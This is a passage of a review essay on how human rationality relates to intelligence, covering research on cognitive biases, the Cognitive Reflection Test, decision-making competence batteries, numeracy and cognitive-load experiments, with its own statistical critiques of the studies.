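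In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) coined the term "dysrationalia" for "the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence". He modelled it on learning disabilities, which psychologists usually define by a gap between a person's intelligence and one particular skill, such as reading. He argued that if such a gap is enough for a disability, a gap between intelligence and rational thinking should count too. He meant the proposal partly as a test case, to make researchers think harder about the role of intelligence in such definitions.

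### How a biased answer arises

Stanovich later explained how intelligent people come to give biased answers. He starts from the idea that people are "cognitive misers" who save effort by accepting the first answer that comes to mind. Many psychologists call the quick, automatic thinking that produces this answer System 1, and the slow, effortful thinking that can correct it System 2. Stanovich's chapter *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2016) sorts errors by the point at which the correction fails.

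A person may reason badly because she never learned the rule she needs. Stanovich calls such rules mindware. For example, someone who has never learned how to combine a medical test result with the rarity of the disease can't correct a bad guess just by concentrating. Cognitive ability should help here only if people with higher ability are more likely to have learned the rule.

A person may know the relevant rule but not notice that she needs it. Ability should then matter little, because being good at hard thinking doesn't help someone who sees no reason to do it. Her answer should depend more on whether she usually checks her first thoughts and whether something in the problem makes her suspicious.

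Or she may notice the problem but fail to hold back her first answer long enough to work out a better one. Doing so takes concentration and working memory, which are closely related to what intelligence tests measure, so the link with ability should be strongest here.

Results from 216 undergraduates suggest that knowing the rules is not enough to solve probability problems well. Students who were better with numbers gave better answers, but this direct link appeared only among those with relatively high general ability and a stronger disposition to think things through.

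The idea of holding back a first answer assumes that everyone starts with the same wrong one. Thompson and colleagues (2018) question this in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*. In one experiment, 224 people judged problems in which a stereotype could conflict with statistics, as when a man sounds like an engineer but nearly everyone in his group is a lawyer. The researchers asked them to answer sometimes from the stereotype and sometimes from the statistics, and gave half of them a strict deadline. When the two conflicted, people with high cognitive capacity did better answering from the statistics than from the stereotype, while the reverse was true for people with low capacity. This pattern held even under the deadline.

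When high-capacity people tried to use the stereotype, the statistics interfered. They seem to have thought of the statistics automatically, so they may often have had no wrong answer to suppress. This is consistent with a link between ability and bias, but not with Stanovich's explanation of it.

### Which biases are related to ability

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tested students on a range of reasoning tasks and compared the results with their SAT scores. About 180 students took part in the first experiment and about 530 in the second. The table shows how strongly SAT scores correlated with avoiding each bias.

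| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what one knows | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | 0.39 | – |
| Judging the quality of arguments without letting one's own opinion interfere | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Trusting a large survey over one vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Judging from a table of counts whether two things are related | – | 0.24 |
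| Testing a hypothesis without changing several things at once | – | 0.22 |
| Not judging a decision more harshly because a better outcome is easy to imagine | – | 0.21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | – | 0.17 |
| All seven tasks in the second experiment combined | – | 0.55 |

In one of the logic items, the premises are that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and the conclusion is that whales walk. The argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but people who know that whales swim tend to reject it. The opposite mistake is to accept "All dogs have four legs, poodles have four legs, so poodles are dogs", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. To avoid both mistakes, a person has to ignore what she knows about animals. The strong correlation with ability fits Stanovich's account, which predicts one for tasks that require holding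 back an answer.

The combined score correlates more strongly than any single task does because errors specific to one task partly cancel out. Later studies, such as *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021), estimate the relation with statistical models that combine many tasks.

Even with a correlation of 0.55, about 22 percent of the students in the top quarter on the SAT would be worse than average at avoiding these biases, if both scores follow bell curves. Some of them would have scored poorly only because they had a bad day, but people who fit the description of dysrationalia seem fairly common. We don't need a special disability to explain them, because when two skills correlate imperfectly, some people will be good at one and poor at the other.

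Scores on different tasks also correlated, mostly between 0.25 and 0.40. Stanovich and West conclude that the errors are not just momentary lapses, which would be unrelated from one task to the next. I agree, but a person who is always careless would also do badly on every task, so we can't tell from the correlations how much of the error comes from lasting carelessness rather than a faulty way of reasoning.

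Some biases had little or no relation to SAT scores even in this early work. These included overconfidence in one's answers to general knowledge questions and the false consensus effect, which is the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's opinions.

On one well-known problem, higher ability was associated with the wrong answer. The students read that one person in 1,000 has AIDS, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of people without it. They then estimated the probability that a random person who tests positive has AIDS. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 would test positive by mistake and one correctly, so the answer is about 2 percent. Students who answered more than 90 percent had higher SAT scores than those who answered less than 10 percent.

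Stanovich and West suggest that the standard answer may not be the right norm for such problems, or that students who gave low answers did not reach them by combining the probabilities. They point out that these students paid less attention to statistics on other problems. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Stanovich and West (1999) also explained the arguments to students, but few then moved towards the standard answer.

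I see no good case for an answer above 90 percent, given the information in the problem. The result makes more sense if people lack the rule for combining these probabilities. Someone who has never learned it may subtract 5 from 100 and answer 95, and being quick with numbers makes this mistake easier.

### Seeing one version or both

In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many of the best-known biases were unrelated to ability. These biases included framing effects, anchoring, the sunk-cost effect (continuing with something because one has already paid for it) and preferences for certainty that violate expected utility theory. In a further experiment, however, students with higher ability were better at avoiding some biases, including those on the logic and card tasks.

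These results depend heavily on how the experiments are designed. In a standard test of framing, people choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, 200 people "will be saved" under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other, 400 people "will die" under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that everyone will. The programmes are the same in both versions, but many people choose the first when they read about lives saved and the second when they read about deaths.

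When Stanovich and West gave the same students both versions, most chose the same programme twice, and these students had significantly higher SAT scores than those who switched. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version, so researchers can't tell whether an individual is consistent. Instead, they compare how much the wording shifts the choices of high scorers and low scorers as groups. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, in which the same research group summarises its work, reports that the shift is hardly smaller among high scorers. It reports the same for anchoring, for judging a decision by its outcome and for several other classic biases.

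The contrast fits Stanovich's account. Seeing both versions can alert people to the conflict, and people with higher cognitive ability are then better at resolving it. When people see only one version, nothing alerts them to the conflict.

The Linda problem has the same feature. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cares about social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations, and then rank several statements about her by probability. Most rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Of 150 students who saw both statements, 81 percent made this mistake. They scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than the other students, a large difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When each person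 judges only one of the two statements, ability makes little difference.

Some critics say the Linda error is only a matter of interpretation. A reader may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, since the other statement mentions feminism. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", which reduced the error rate from 85 to 57 percent. Misreading therefore explains some of the errors but not most. Stanovich and West also argue that the literal reading must be the better one, because abler people favour it. That seems less convincing to me, because people also score higher on intelligence tests by taking questions literally.

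One statistical reason to be cautious about the finding that ability is unrelated to some biases is that the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. A reader of *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, an online summary of this research, suspects that the correlations would be much higher in a full range of people. But a narrow range reduces strong and weak correlations by roughly the same proportion, so it can't explain why ability is related to some biases and not others. If ability varied 1.5 times as much in the population as among the students, the standard correction would raise a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.56, but one of 0.05 only to about 0.07.

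The other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that studies could miss a modest role for ability. Suppose the wording of a problem shifts low scorers' answers by 0.6 standard deviations and high scorers' by 0.4. A between-subjects study needs about 25 times as many people to detect this difference as to detect the average framing effect. Several studies that find no difference are still good evidence against a large role.

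Evidence on whether abler people are less prone to anchoring is mixed. In a typical experiment, people consider an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity or a price, and their estimates move towards that number. *It's education, not gender* reviews several studies of who is most affected. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz found in 2009 that people with high CRT scores were less prone to some other biases but just as prone to anchoring. Bergman and colleagues also found in 2010 that people with high CRT scores were just as prone to anchoring, but those who scored higher on a different measure of ability were significantly less prone to it.

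I think the difference between the two designs matters more for coherence than any single correlation, because it suggests that abler people are better at keeping their answers consistent when they can compare them, but that the wording of a problem influences them about as much as it influences anyone else. Some may recognise the problem and repeat their first answer, in which case their two choices would agree but both would depend on which version they read first. Similarly, some of the economists in the snack experiment by Harbaugh and colleagues chose bundles to stay consistent rather than to get what they liked.

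Budget experiments also present many similar choices in one sitting, which makes it easier to stay consistent. Their results may therefore overstate how much ability helps when people make related decisions months apart.

### Myside bias and the bias blind spot

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate and produce arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions. When people list arguments on an issue, for example, they usually give more for their own side than for the other. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) report that this gap did not correlate with cognitive ability, and that other tests of myside bias also show very little relation to intelligence.

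This may be compatible with the correlations of 0.36 and 0.37 for judging arguments without letting one's own opinion interfere, because doing well on that task required following a rule against using prior beliefs. Someone who is just listing arguments may never think of her own opinion as something to correct for. Here too, ability seems to help people avoid a bias mainly when they have some warning of it.

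Most people believe they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found that this blind spot was somewhat larger among people who scored higher on several measures of ability and reflective thinking, although these people were generally no better at avoiding the biases. They may have assumed that because they do better than others on most mental tasks, they also do better at avoiding bias. But the finding is not well established, since in 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between the blind spot and students' verbal SAT scores.

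Some researchers argue that ability can make people more biased. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread, and told some that it was about a skin cream and others that it was about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. They read the gun-control table more accurately mainly when the correct reading suited their politics, so the two political sides disagreed most among the most numerate people. Kahan argues that people use their skill to check an unwelcome conclusion but accept a welcome one at once, which he calls motivated numeracy.

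Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Even if numerate people do read such tables differently, they may not be protecting their politics, because someone who already has good evidence about gun laws may reasonably suspect that a surprising table contains a mistake. It is fair to object that Kahan asked participants what the table showed, not whether it was true. Still, the null result from a representative sample is stronger evidence, and it agrees with the other research on myside bias.

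### What high scorers on the CRT choose

The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people notice that their first answer needs checking, which Stanovich thinks intelligence tests miss. Besides the bat-and-ball problem, Frederick asked how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. His last question was how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is 47 days, rather than the tempting 24, because the patch doubles on the last day.

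People who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong thought it was easier than people who got it right did. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered correctly guessed 62 percent. This suggests that many people who gave the wrong answer never noticed any difficulty.

Frederick then compared the choices of people who solved none of the three problems with those of people who solved all three.

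| Option chosen | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|
| $3,800 next month instead of $3,400 this month | 35% | 60% |
| $1,100 in ten years instead of $100 now | 47% | 57% |
| A 45-minute massage in November instead of a 30-minute one in two weeks | 28% | 27% |
| A 75% chance of winning $200 instead of a sure $100 | 19% | 38% |
| A 75% chance of losing $200 instead of a sure loss of $100 | 54% | 31% |
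| A 3% chance of losing $7,000 instead of a sure loss of $100 | 63% | 28% |

How much more patient high scorers were than low scorers depended on the choice. The gap was large for waiting one month for money, where refusing the later payment implies a discount rate of 280 percent a year. It was small for waits of ten years, and there was no gap for the massage. This fits Frederick's suggestion that reflection helps people see good reasons for waiting when such reasons exist. It is weaker evidence that high scorers mind waiting less, although they were willing to pay only about half as much as low scorers for overnight delivery of a book.

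In the gambles, low scorers avoided risk when they could win money and took it when they could lose money, as prospect theory predicts. High scorers did not show this reversal. As with Frederick's million-dollar gamble, random error can't explain why the two groups chose differently on the gamble for $200. High scorers' choices were closer to what expected utility theory implies for small sums, but 62 percent of them still took a sure $100 over that gamble, which was worth $150 on average.

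The relation was weak across all his questions. CRT scores correlated at 0.12 with patience and at 0.22 with taking gambles on gains that paid more on average. The Wonderlic intelligence test predicted choices better than the CRT on some gambles over losses but had no relation to patience.

A correlation between CRT scores and a preference also doesn't show that low scorers are making a mistake, because scores can predict choices that it would be strange to call errors. Two-thirds of low scorers preferred *People* to the *New Yorker*, while 64 percent of high scorers preferred the *New Yorker*. Scores were unrelated to choices between apples and oranges or Pepsi and Coke.

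The CRT is better at predicting biases in reasoning. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that the test explained a substantial part of people's scores on these tasks even after they controlled for intelligence and other individual differences. They argue that it measures how readily people accept an easy answer, and does so better than questionnaires because it relies on what people do instead of how they describe themselves.

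Some of this success may come from the tests being similar. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* lists denominator neglect among the biases related to CRT scores. A person with this bias would rather draw from a bowl with 8 winning balls out of 100 than from one with 1 out of 10, because 8 is more than 1. Like the CRT problems, the choice between bowls is a short question about numbers with a tempting wrong answer, so we should expect the same people to do well on both.

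### Whether the CRT measures reflection or arithmetic

Frederick's best evidence that the CRT measures reflection comes from comparing the bat-and-ball problem with an ordinary arithmetic problem, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. Finding the price of the bagel takes the same steps, with less convenient numbers, but people get it wrong far less often. Since the arithmetic is no easier, the bat-and-ball problem must be hard because of its tempting wrong answer.

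But differences in mathematical skill may still decide who solves a problem, even if its tempting answer makes it hard for everyone. *The False Allure of Fast Lures* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2020) compared CRT items with standard maths problems, some of which also had a tempting wrong answer. A single ability explained performance on all of them. Items that were better maths problems were better predictors of other reasoning and choices, whether or not they had a tempting answer. A meta-analysis by Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) likewise attributed differences in CRT scores mainly to general intelligence and numerical ability. In Frederick's own data, CRT scores also correlated more strongly with the maths part of the SAT (0.46) than with the verbal part (0.24).

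Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, tried to separate two abilities the CRT requires: resisting the tempting answer and calculating the right one. On the bat-and-ball problem, someone who answers 10 cents has not resisted the tempting answer, while someone who gives a different wrong answer has resisted it but miscalculated. Sinayev and Peters found that numerical ability explained why the CRT predicts good decisions, and that resisting the tempting answer added nothing to the prediction.

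A defender of reflection can object that this method can hardly distinguish resisting the first answer from solving the problem, because, as Frederick observes, nearly everyone who avoids answering 10 cents gives the right answer. He also found that men did better than women on the CRT even when he controlled for SAT maths scores. Women's mistakes were more often the tempting answer than men's were, which suggests that the test measures something besides mathematical skill.

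Critics can reply that noticing the error may depend on skill. A person who is comfortable with numbers may see at a glance that $1.00 and 10 cents differ by only 90 cents. She would look reflective without having any special habit of checking her answers, much like the people in Thompson's experiment who thought of the statistics automatically.

The bat-and-ball problem is now famous, which further complicates the dispute. People who take part in many online studies score higher even the first time researchers test them, so an interest in such puzzles probably explains much of their advantage. Repeated exposure has only a small effect on scores.

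Willadsen and colleagues tested the Danish children with problems that need no arithmetic. They asked what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place, and what hatches from a butterfly egg. The tempting answers are "first" and "a baby butterfly", but the correct ones are "second" and "a caterpillar". Children who did better on this test were less likely to switch back and forth on price lists for both risk and delay. Skill with numbers therefore can't be the only reason such tests predict consistent choices, though the children who answered correctly may simply have been paying more attention.

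I think the evidence suggests that the CRT mainly measures adults' mathematical skill and, to a lesser extent, whether they check their answers. Its modest correlations with consistent choice in budget and lottery experiments are therefore poor evidence that a reflective temperament makes people more coherent, since skill with numbers could explain them just as well.

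## Decision-skill batteries, numeracy and general intelligence

If the CRT mostly measures mathematical skill, it can't show whether some people have a separate decision-making skill. To test for such a skill, psychologists give the same people many different decision tasks. They check whether people who do well on one task also do well on the others, and whether the scores predict anything that an intelligence test does not.

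### The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery

The best-studied battery comes from Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*. They tested 360 people aged 18 to 88, recruited through social services and community groups in Pittsburgh. They started with seven tasks, but later analyses use six. The table gives an example item from each task, with the task's reliability in that sample and in a later sample of 30-year-olds. Reliability here means how closely a person's answers agree across different items of the same task.

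| Task | Sample item | Reliability, first sample | Reliability, 30-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rate the quality of beef that is "80% lean", and later of beef that is "20% fat". The ratings should match. | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | You have paid $100 towards a $200 ring, and another shop now sells it for $90. You should buy it there. | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Applying decision rules | Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating. Find it in a table of five players. | 0.73 | 0.67 |
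| Consistency in risk perception | Judge your chance of dying in a terrorist attack, and of dying from any cause. The first should not be higher. | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Under- and overconfidence | Say whether a robin's eggs are orange (an item from the youth version), and how sure you are. Average confidence should match the share of correct answers. | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Recognising social norms | Estimate how many people your age in 100 think it is sometimes OK to steal. Estimates should follow what people actually said. | 0.64 | 0.57 |

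Only the framing task directly tests whether a person's preferences are coherent, because it compares her answers to two versions of the same problem. The risk task tests whether her beliefs about probability are consistent. In the decision-rule task, she reads what Lisa wants and works out the answer from that, so the task doesn't involve her own preferences.

The decision-rule task contributes most to what the six tasks have in common. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (2018), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave the battery to 214 people aged 30. They estimated a single skill behind all six tasks, which correlated at 0.84 with decision-rule scores but only 0.40 with framing, 0.31 with sunk costs and 0.17 with confidence. *Decision-Making Competence* (2020), a review by the battery's designers, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, reports that the decision-rule task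 is also more closely related to fluid intelligence than the sunk-cost task is.

The reliability of the total score depends on what one wants it to measure. Parker and colleagues report a figure of 0.81 for the 30-year-olds, which describes how well the total would agree with a total from similar items on the same six tasks. But the tasks correlated with one another at only 0.15 on average. If we treat them as a sample of all the decision tasks that researchers might have chosen, the standard formula gives:

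reliability = 6 × 0.15 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.15) ≈ 0.51

So a person's total score is a fairly good guide to how she would do on these tasks again, but a poor guide to how she would do on six different ones.

Some of the differences between people last. Of the 30-year-olds, 146 had taken a youth version of the battery at 19, and their total scores at the two ages correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after the researchers controlled for measures of cognitive ability. The decision-rule task was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.17 for framing and 0.07 for consistency in risk perception.

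The low correlation for framing is weak evidence about whether the trait itself changes, because the youth version had only five pairs of framing questions and a reliability of about 0.19. Correcting for this and for the adult version's reliability of 0.70 raises the correlation to about 0.47, though such a large correction makes the result very uncertain. For risk perception, the same correction gives only about 0.13, so the people who judged risks consistently at 19 may really have been different from those who did so at 30.

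### Whether the battery predicts life outcomes beyond intelligence

In the first sample, total scores on the battery correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices and 0.50 with reading comprehension. The battery's test-retest correlation was 0.73. Correcting for measurement error, using this figure and the matrix test's reliability of 0.76, raises the 0.61 correlation to about 0.82. The wide range of ages and backgrounds probably increased the correlation, but the battery could not have measured much skill separate from intelligence in this sample.

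Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also asked participants which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff examined these outcomes one by one in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). They counted an outcome only for people who could have experienced it, so someone who had never flown could not score badly for missing a flight.

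| Outcome | Lower half on the battery | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% |
| Evicted before a lease ended | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| Locked keys in the car | 56.1% | 52.5% |
| More than $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |
| Average over all 41 outcomes | 32.3% | 24.8% |

Poverty explains part of this pattern. People recruited through an organisation that served poorer people tended to score lower on the battery (a correlation of −0.52). After Parker and colleagues controlled for age and this measure of poverty, the link between battery scores and the overall share of bad outcomes weakened from −0.26 to −0.15. The link with bankruptcy almost disappeared, while the link with eviction hardly changed. The researchers also acknowledge that some outcomes are doubtful signs of a bad decision. A divorce, for example,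 may be the best way out of a bad marriage, or the other spouse's choice.

According to the 2020 review, battery scores were still linked to outcomes after the researchers controlled for matrix scores, reading comprehension, socio-economic status and demographics. This is the main evidence that the battery measures something besides intelligence. But controlling for an intelligence test removes only the part of intelligence that the test captures. Suppose true intelligence correlates at 0.4 with avoiding bad outcomes, and the battery predicts them only because it also reflects intelligence. With the matrix test's reliability of 0.76, controlling for matrix scores would still leave a correlation of about 0.09 between the battery and the outcomes. Adding a reading test would reduce this correlation but might not eliminate it. A small link that remains after such controls is therefore weak evidence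 for a separate skill.

The follow-up to age 30 has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it used ability measures taken when the participants were about 11. The researchers had recruited them as children for a study of drug abuse, some because their fathers had a substance use disorder. Adults with higher battery scores had been less delinquent at 14, but the correlation shrank from −0.20 to −0.05 after controlling for childhood ability. The correlation with the number of sexual partners in the year before the age-16 assessment shrank from −0.31 to −0.15. With this control, most of the adult battery's links with other measures were no longer statistically significant. More links remained significant for the youth version, which over 500 people had taken, but many were small.

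These behaviours also came before the tests, so the scores cannot show that poor decision skills caused them. Parker and colleagues add that risky behaviour need not be irrational if it follows from what a person believes and values. A teenager who has many partners may be making mistakes, or may want different things from one who has none.

### A broader test of rational thinking

Six tasks cover only a small part of what psychologists mean by rationality. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, West and Toplak therefore presented the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, whose 20 subtests include tests of probabilistic and statistical reasoning. They wanted it to measure what they believe intelligence tests leave out.

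The battery's total score correlated at 0.695 with a short ability test made up of antonyms, analogies and a word checklist, according to figures that Burgoyne and colleagues cite. This means that the two totals share about 48 percent of their variation, before any correction for measurement error. The probabilistic and statistical subtests correlated with ability at about 0.50. Stanovich and West had earlier found a correlation of 0.55 between SAT scores and seven combined reasoning tasks, so broadening the battery has not weakened the measured link between rationality and intelligence.

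### How researchers estimate a common factor

A total score reflects the skill that the tasks have in common, but also luck and skills that matter for only one task. Latent-variable models are designed to separate these. In such a model, an unobserved skill, or factor, is assumed to affect performance on several tasks and to explain why people's scores on them are correlated.

Burgoyne and colleagues did this with 331 adults aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta, about half of whom had never attended college. They used three rationality tasks, including one with seven problems like the Linda problem and one with problems like that of the engineer and the lawyers, in which a stereotype conflicts with statistics.

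In the third, people saw cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and a rule that any card with an A has an even number on the other side. They had to pick the two cards that could show the rule to be false, which are the A and the 7. Many people pick the A and the 4 instead. Participants solved an average of 0.74 of the 10 card problems, fewer than the roughly 1.7 they would have solved by picking two cards at random.

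Scores on the Linda and stereotype problems correlated at 0.49, the Linda and card problems at 0.29, and the stereotype and card problems at 0.19. If a single factor explains all three correlations, each one equals the product of the two tasks' correlations with that factor. Calling these *l* for the Linda problems, *s* for the stereotype problems and *c* for the cards gives:

*l* × *s* = 0.49, *l* × *c* = 0.29, *s* × *c* = 0.19

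Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *l*² ≈ 0.75, so *l* is about 0.86. That makes *s* about 0.57 and *c* about 0.34, almost exactly the values the researchers report. The factor therefore mostly reflects the Linda problems and has little to do with the cards. Nearly any three positive correlations have a solution like this, so finding one is no evidence that a single skill underlies the tasks.

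The researchers estimated general intelligence from ten further tests of reasoning, working memory and attention. It correlated with the rationality factor at 0.54. This figure already allows for measurement error, because the model separates out errors that affect only one task. A model that treated the two factors as identical fitted the data much worse.

They then attributed as much of the variation in every task as they could to general intelligence, and found that the rationality tasks still had something in common. General intelligence accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores on the Linda problems, and a second factor, which only the rationality tasks shared, accounted for about 53 percent.

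That second factor could be a general skill of thinking rationally or something much narrower. In both tasks that define it, people are tempted to trust a stereotype over a rule of probability, so it may reflect resistance to stereotypes or familiarity with this question format. Burgoyne and colleagues accept that the shared format may have inflated the factor.

They also left out a fourth task, in which people estimated the probability that a patient who tests positive has a disease. People who did better on the other tasks were less accurate on this one, just as students with higher SAT scores were on the AIDS problem. Excluding the task made sense because a factor that included it would have been hard to interpret. But if people who get one probability problem right tend to get another wrong, "rationality" is not a single skill even within probability.

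The same study offers some support for the idea that people need to hold back their first answer. The researchers measured attention control with tasks such as looking away from a flashing asterisk to spot a letter on the other side of the screen. Attention control correlated at 0.49 with rationality and explained nearly all of the link between rationality and working memory. But attention control and fluid intelligence correlated so strongly, at 0.93, that the researchers could separate them only after dropping one attention task. The data therefore can't show that people resist wrong answers through attention control rather than reasoning ability.

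### Twins and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh reached the opposite conclusion about whether rationality is a skill separate from intelligence. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Bates analysed data on 1,570 Australian twins who had taken the CRT and tests of vocabulary, number reasoning and patterns in sequences.

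Bates compared three models of how rationality relates to intelligence. RiotIQ's summary, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, describes one in which rationality was separate from intelligence, one in which it overlapped with intelligence but added something of its own, and one in which it fell entirely within intelligence. The third fitted best. Bates also found that genes strongly influenced both intelligence and CRT scores, and that much of the overlap between the two was genetic. He concluded that irrationality is "far from being what IQ tests miss" and that measures of it are among the best intelligence tests available.

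The conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Bates measured rationality only with the CRT, which depends heavily on mathematical skill, so it is unsurprising that it belongs with tests of number reasoning. The study can't show whether the ability to avoid framing effects, sunk costs and overconfidence is also part of intelligence. The Japanese twin study found little sign of a genetic link between IQ and the classic Allais violation, which suggests that the ability to avoid at least one kind of incoherence may not be part of intelligence.

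Defenders of a separate skill can object more generally that short puzzles mainly measure what people can do when they try, because people taking them know that there is a problem to solve and that the answer matters. In everyday life, nobody tells them that a price or a headline calls for careful thought, so a habit of checking may matter more and intelligence less. The framing experiments support this, because ability helped when people saw both versions of a problem but made little difference when they saw only one.

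Direct measures of such habits have so far added little explanatory power. In a study by West, Toplak and Stanovich that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, a combined measure of thinking dispositions explained only another 3 percent of the variation in rational thinking after controlling for SAT scores. This may understate the role of dispositions, since they were measured with questionnaires and the rational thinking tasks were themselves puzzles.

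In a 2016 study by Jackson and colleagues, people did better on reasoning tests if they had higher fluid intelligence, were less ready to feel confident, and demanded more certainty before acting on an answer. Together these three traits explained all of the correlation between the tests. If this result holds up, the tests share something besides intelligence, but it may be a habit of caution about one's own answers rather than a special ability to reason.

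### Numeracy as a rival explanation

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities and proportions, could also explain why people who do well on one decision task do well on others. The psychologist Edward Cokely and his colleagues argue that numeracy predicts good decisions better than general intelligence does. One reason to take this seriously is that numeracy is partly knowledge, and two equally intelligent people may not both have been taught how to combine probabilities.

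In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, people who were better at completing number series gave less accurate answers to the disease problems, with a correlation of 0.28 between their scores and the size of their errors. The correlation for Raven's matrices was similar, at 0.32. On the Linda problems, both skills went with better answers, with correlations of 0.40 for number series and 0.39 for matrices. Skill with number patterns thus had no special advantage over reasoning about shapes. These results show that general skill with numbers is not enough to answer such problems well, but they don't refute Cokely's claim, because completing a number series requires no understanding of probability.

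Numeracy tests have a built-in advantage over intelligence tests in predicting performance on decision tasks. Many of these tasks contain percentages, prices or odds, so a numeracy test shares some material with the tasks it is supposed to predict. It could therefore be the better predictor even if numeracy did nothing to make a person's preferences more coherent. Sinayev and Peters's finding that numerical ability explains why the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts good decisions is open to this objection. A fairer comparison would include choices that require no calculation.

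Motivation could also link numeracy to decision skill. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues cite evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard do better both on numeracy tests and on the team's decision battery. Such people may have learned more mathematics and may also take more care over each question, so the two scores could be related even if neither skill improved the other.

Showing that numeracy causes better decisions would require an experiment that improves numeracy and then measures people's choices. The experiments that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues review trained other skills. Zwilling and colleagues found in 2019 that training in basic cognitive abilities improved scores on the decision battery, compared with practice at processing visual information quickly. Jacobson and colleagues found in 2012 that high school students became better at the decision tasks, and learned more history,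 when their course taught decision principles through the choices of historical figures.

These results suggest that people can get better at the tasks in the battery by practising general abilities or by learning the relevant principles. But the history course taught the kind of rule that the battery tests, so its students may have recognised the problems without becoming more coherent in their own choices. A test of numeracy training would need to avoid this problem. For example, researchers could teach randomly chosen people about probability and then see whether they became more consistent in choosing between ordinary goods, where there are no odds to calculate.

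## Experiments on mental load, time pressure, fatigue, scarcity and schooling

People who do well on intelligence tests also differ from others in schooling, income and habits, so a correlation between ability and consistency doesn't show that one causes the other. Experiments can provide better evidence of causation. If researchers randomly assign some people to choose under conditions that make thinking harder, and those people contradict themselves more than the others do, the conditions are probably responsible.

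### Making budget choices while remembering a number

*Economic rationality under cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2017) reports an experiment with 178 students in Athens. In each round, the students saw a number for four seconds, then made one of 60 choices in the standard budget task, did a sum or clicked a button, and then typed the number from memory. The number had eight digits for 87 of the students and one digit for the other 91. A correctly remembered number could earn them €9 and a correct sum €7, so they had good reason to concentrate on the number.

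The arithmetic problems were a check that the mental load worked. Students had 11 seconds to add two numbers or to multiply two numbers, such as 7 and 16.

| Result | One digit to remember | Eight digits to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications correct | 55.8% | 39.1% |
| Additions correct | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Button clicked in time | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Average CCEI | 0.927 | 0.939 |
| Choices consistent with GARP (Houtman-Maks index, out of 60) | 52.0 | 51.7 |
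| Choices with more points in the more expensive account | 33.3% | 34.2% |

The longer number clearly impaired the students' arithmetic, but it did not significantly change any measure of consistency, how often they made dominated choices or how much risk they took. The students were also not clicking at random, which would have produced an average CCEI of about 0.78.

With groups of this size, the researchers had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a CCEI gap of 0.05, which is large, about the same as the gap between older and younger Dutch adults. They also say they could have detected a difference of one choice on the Houtman-Maks index, but they based this on the spread of scores in the Dutch experiment, which had only 25 choices. Scores varied much more over 60 choices, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect was about 2.6 choices.

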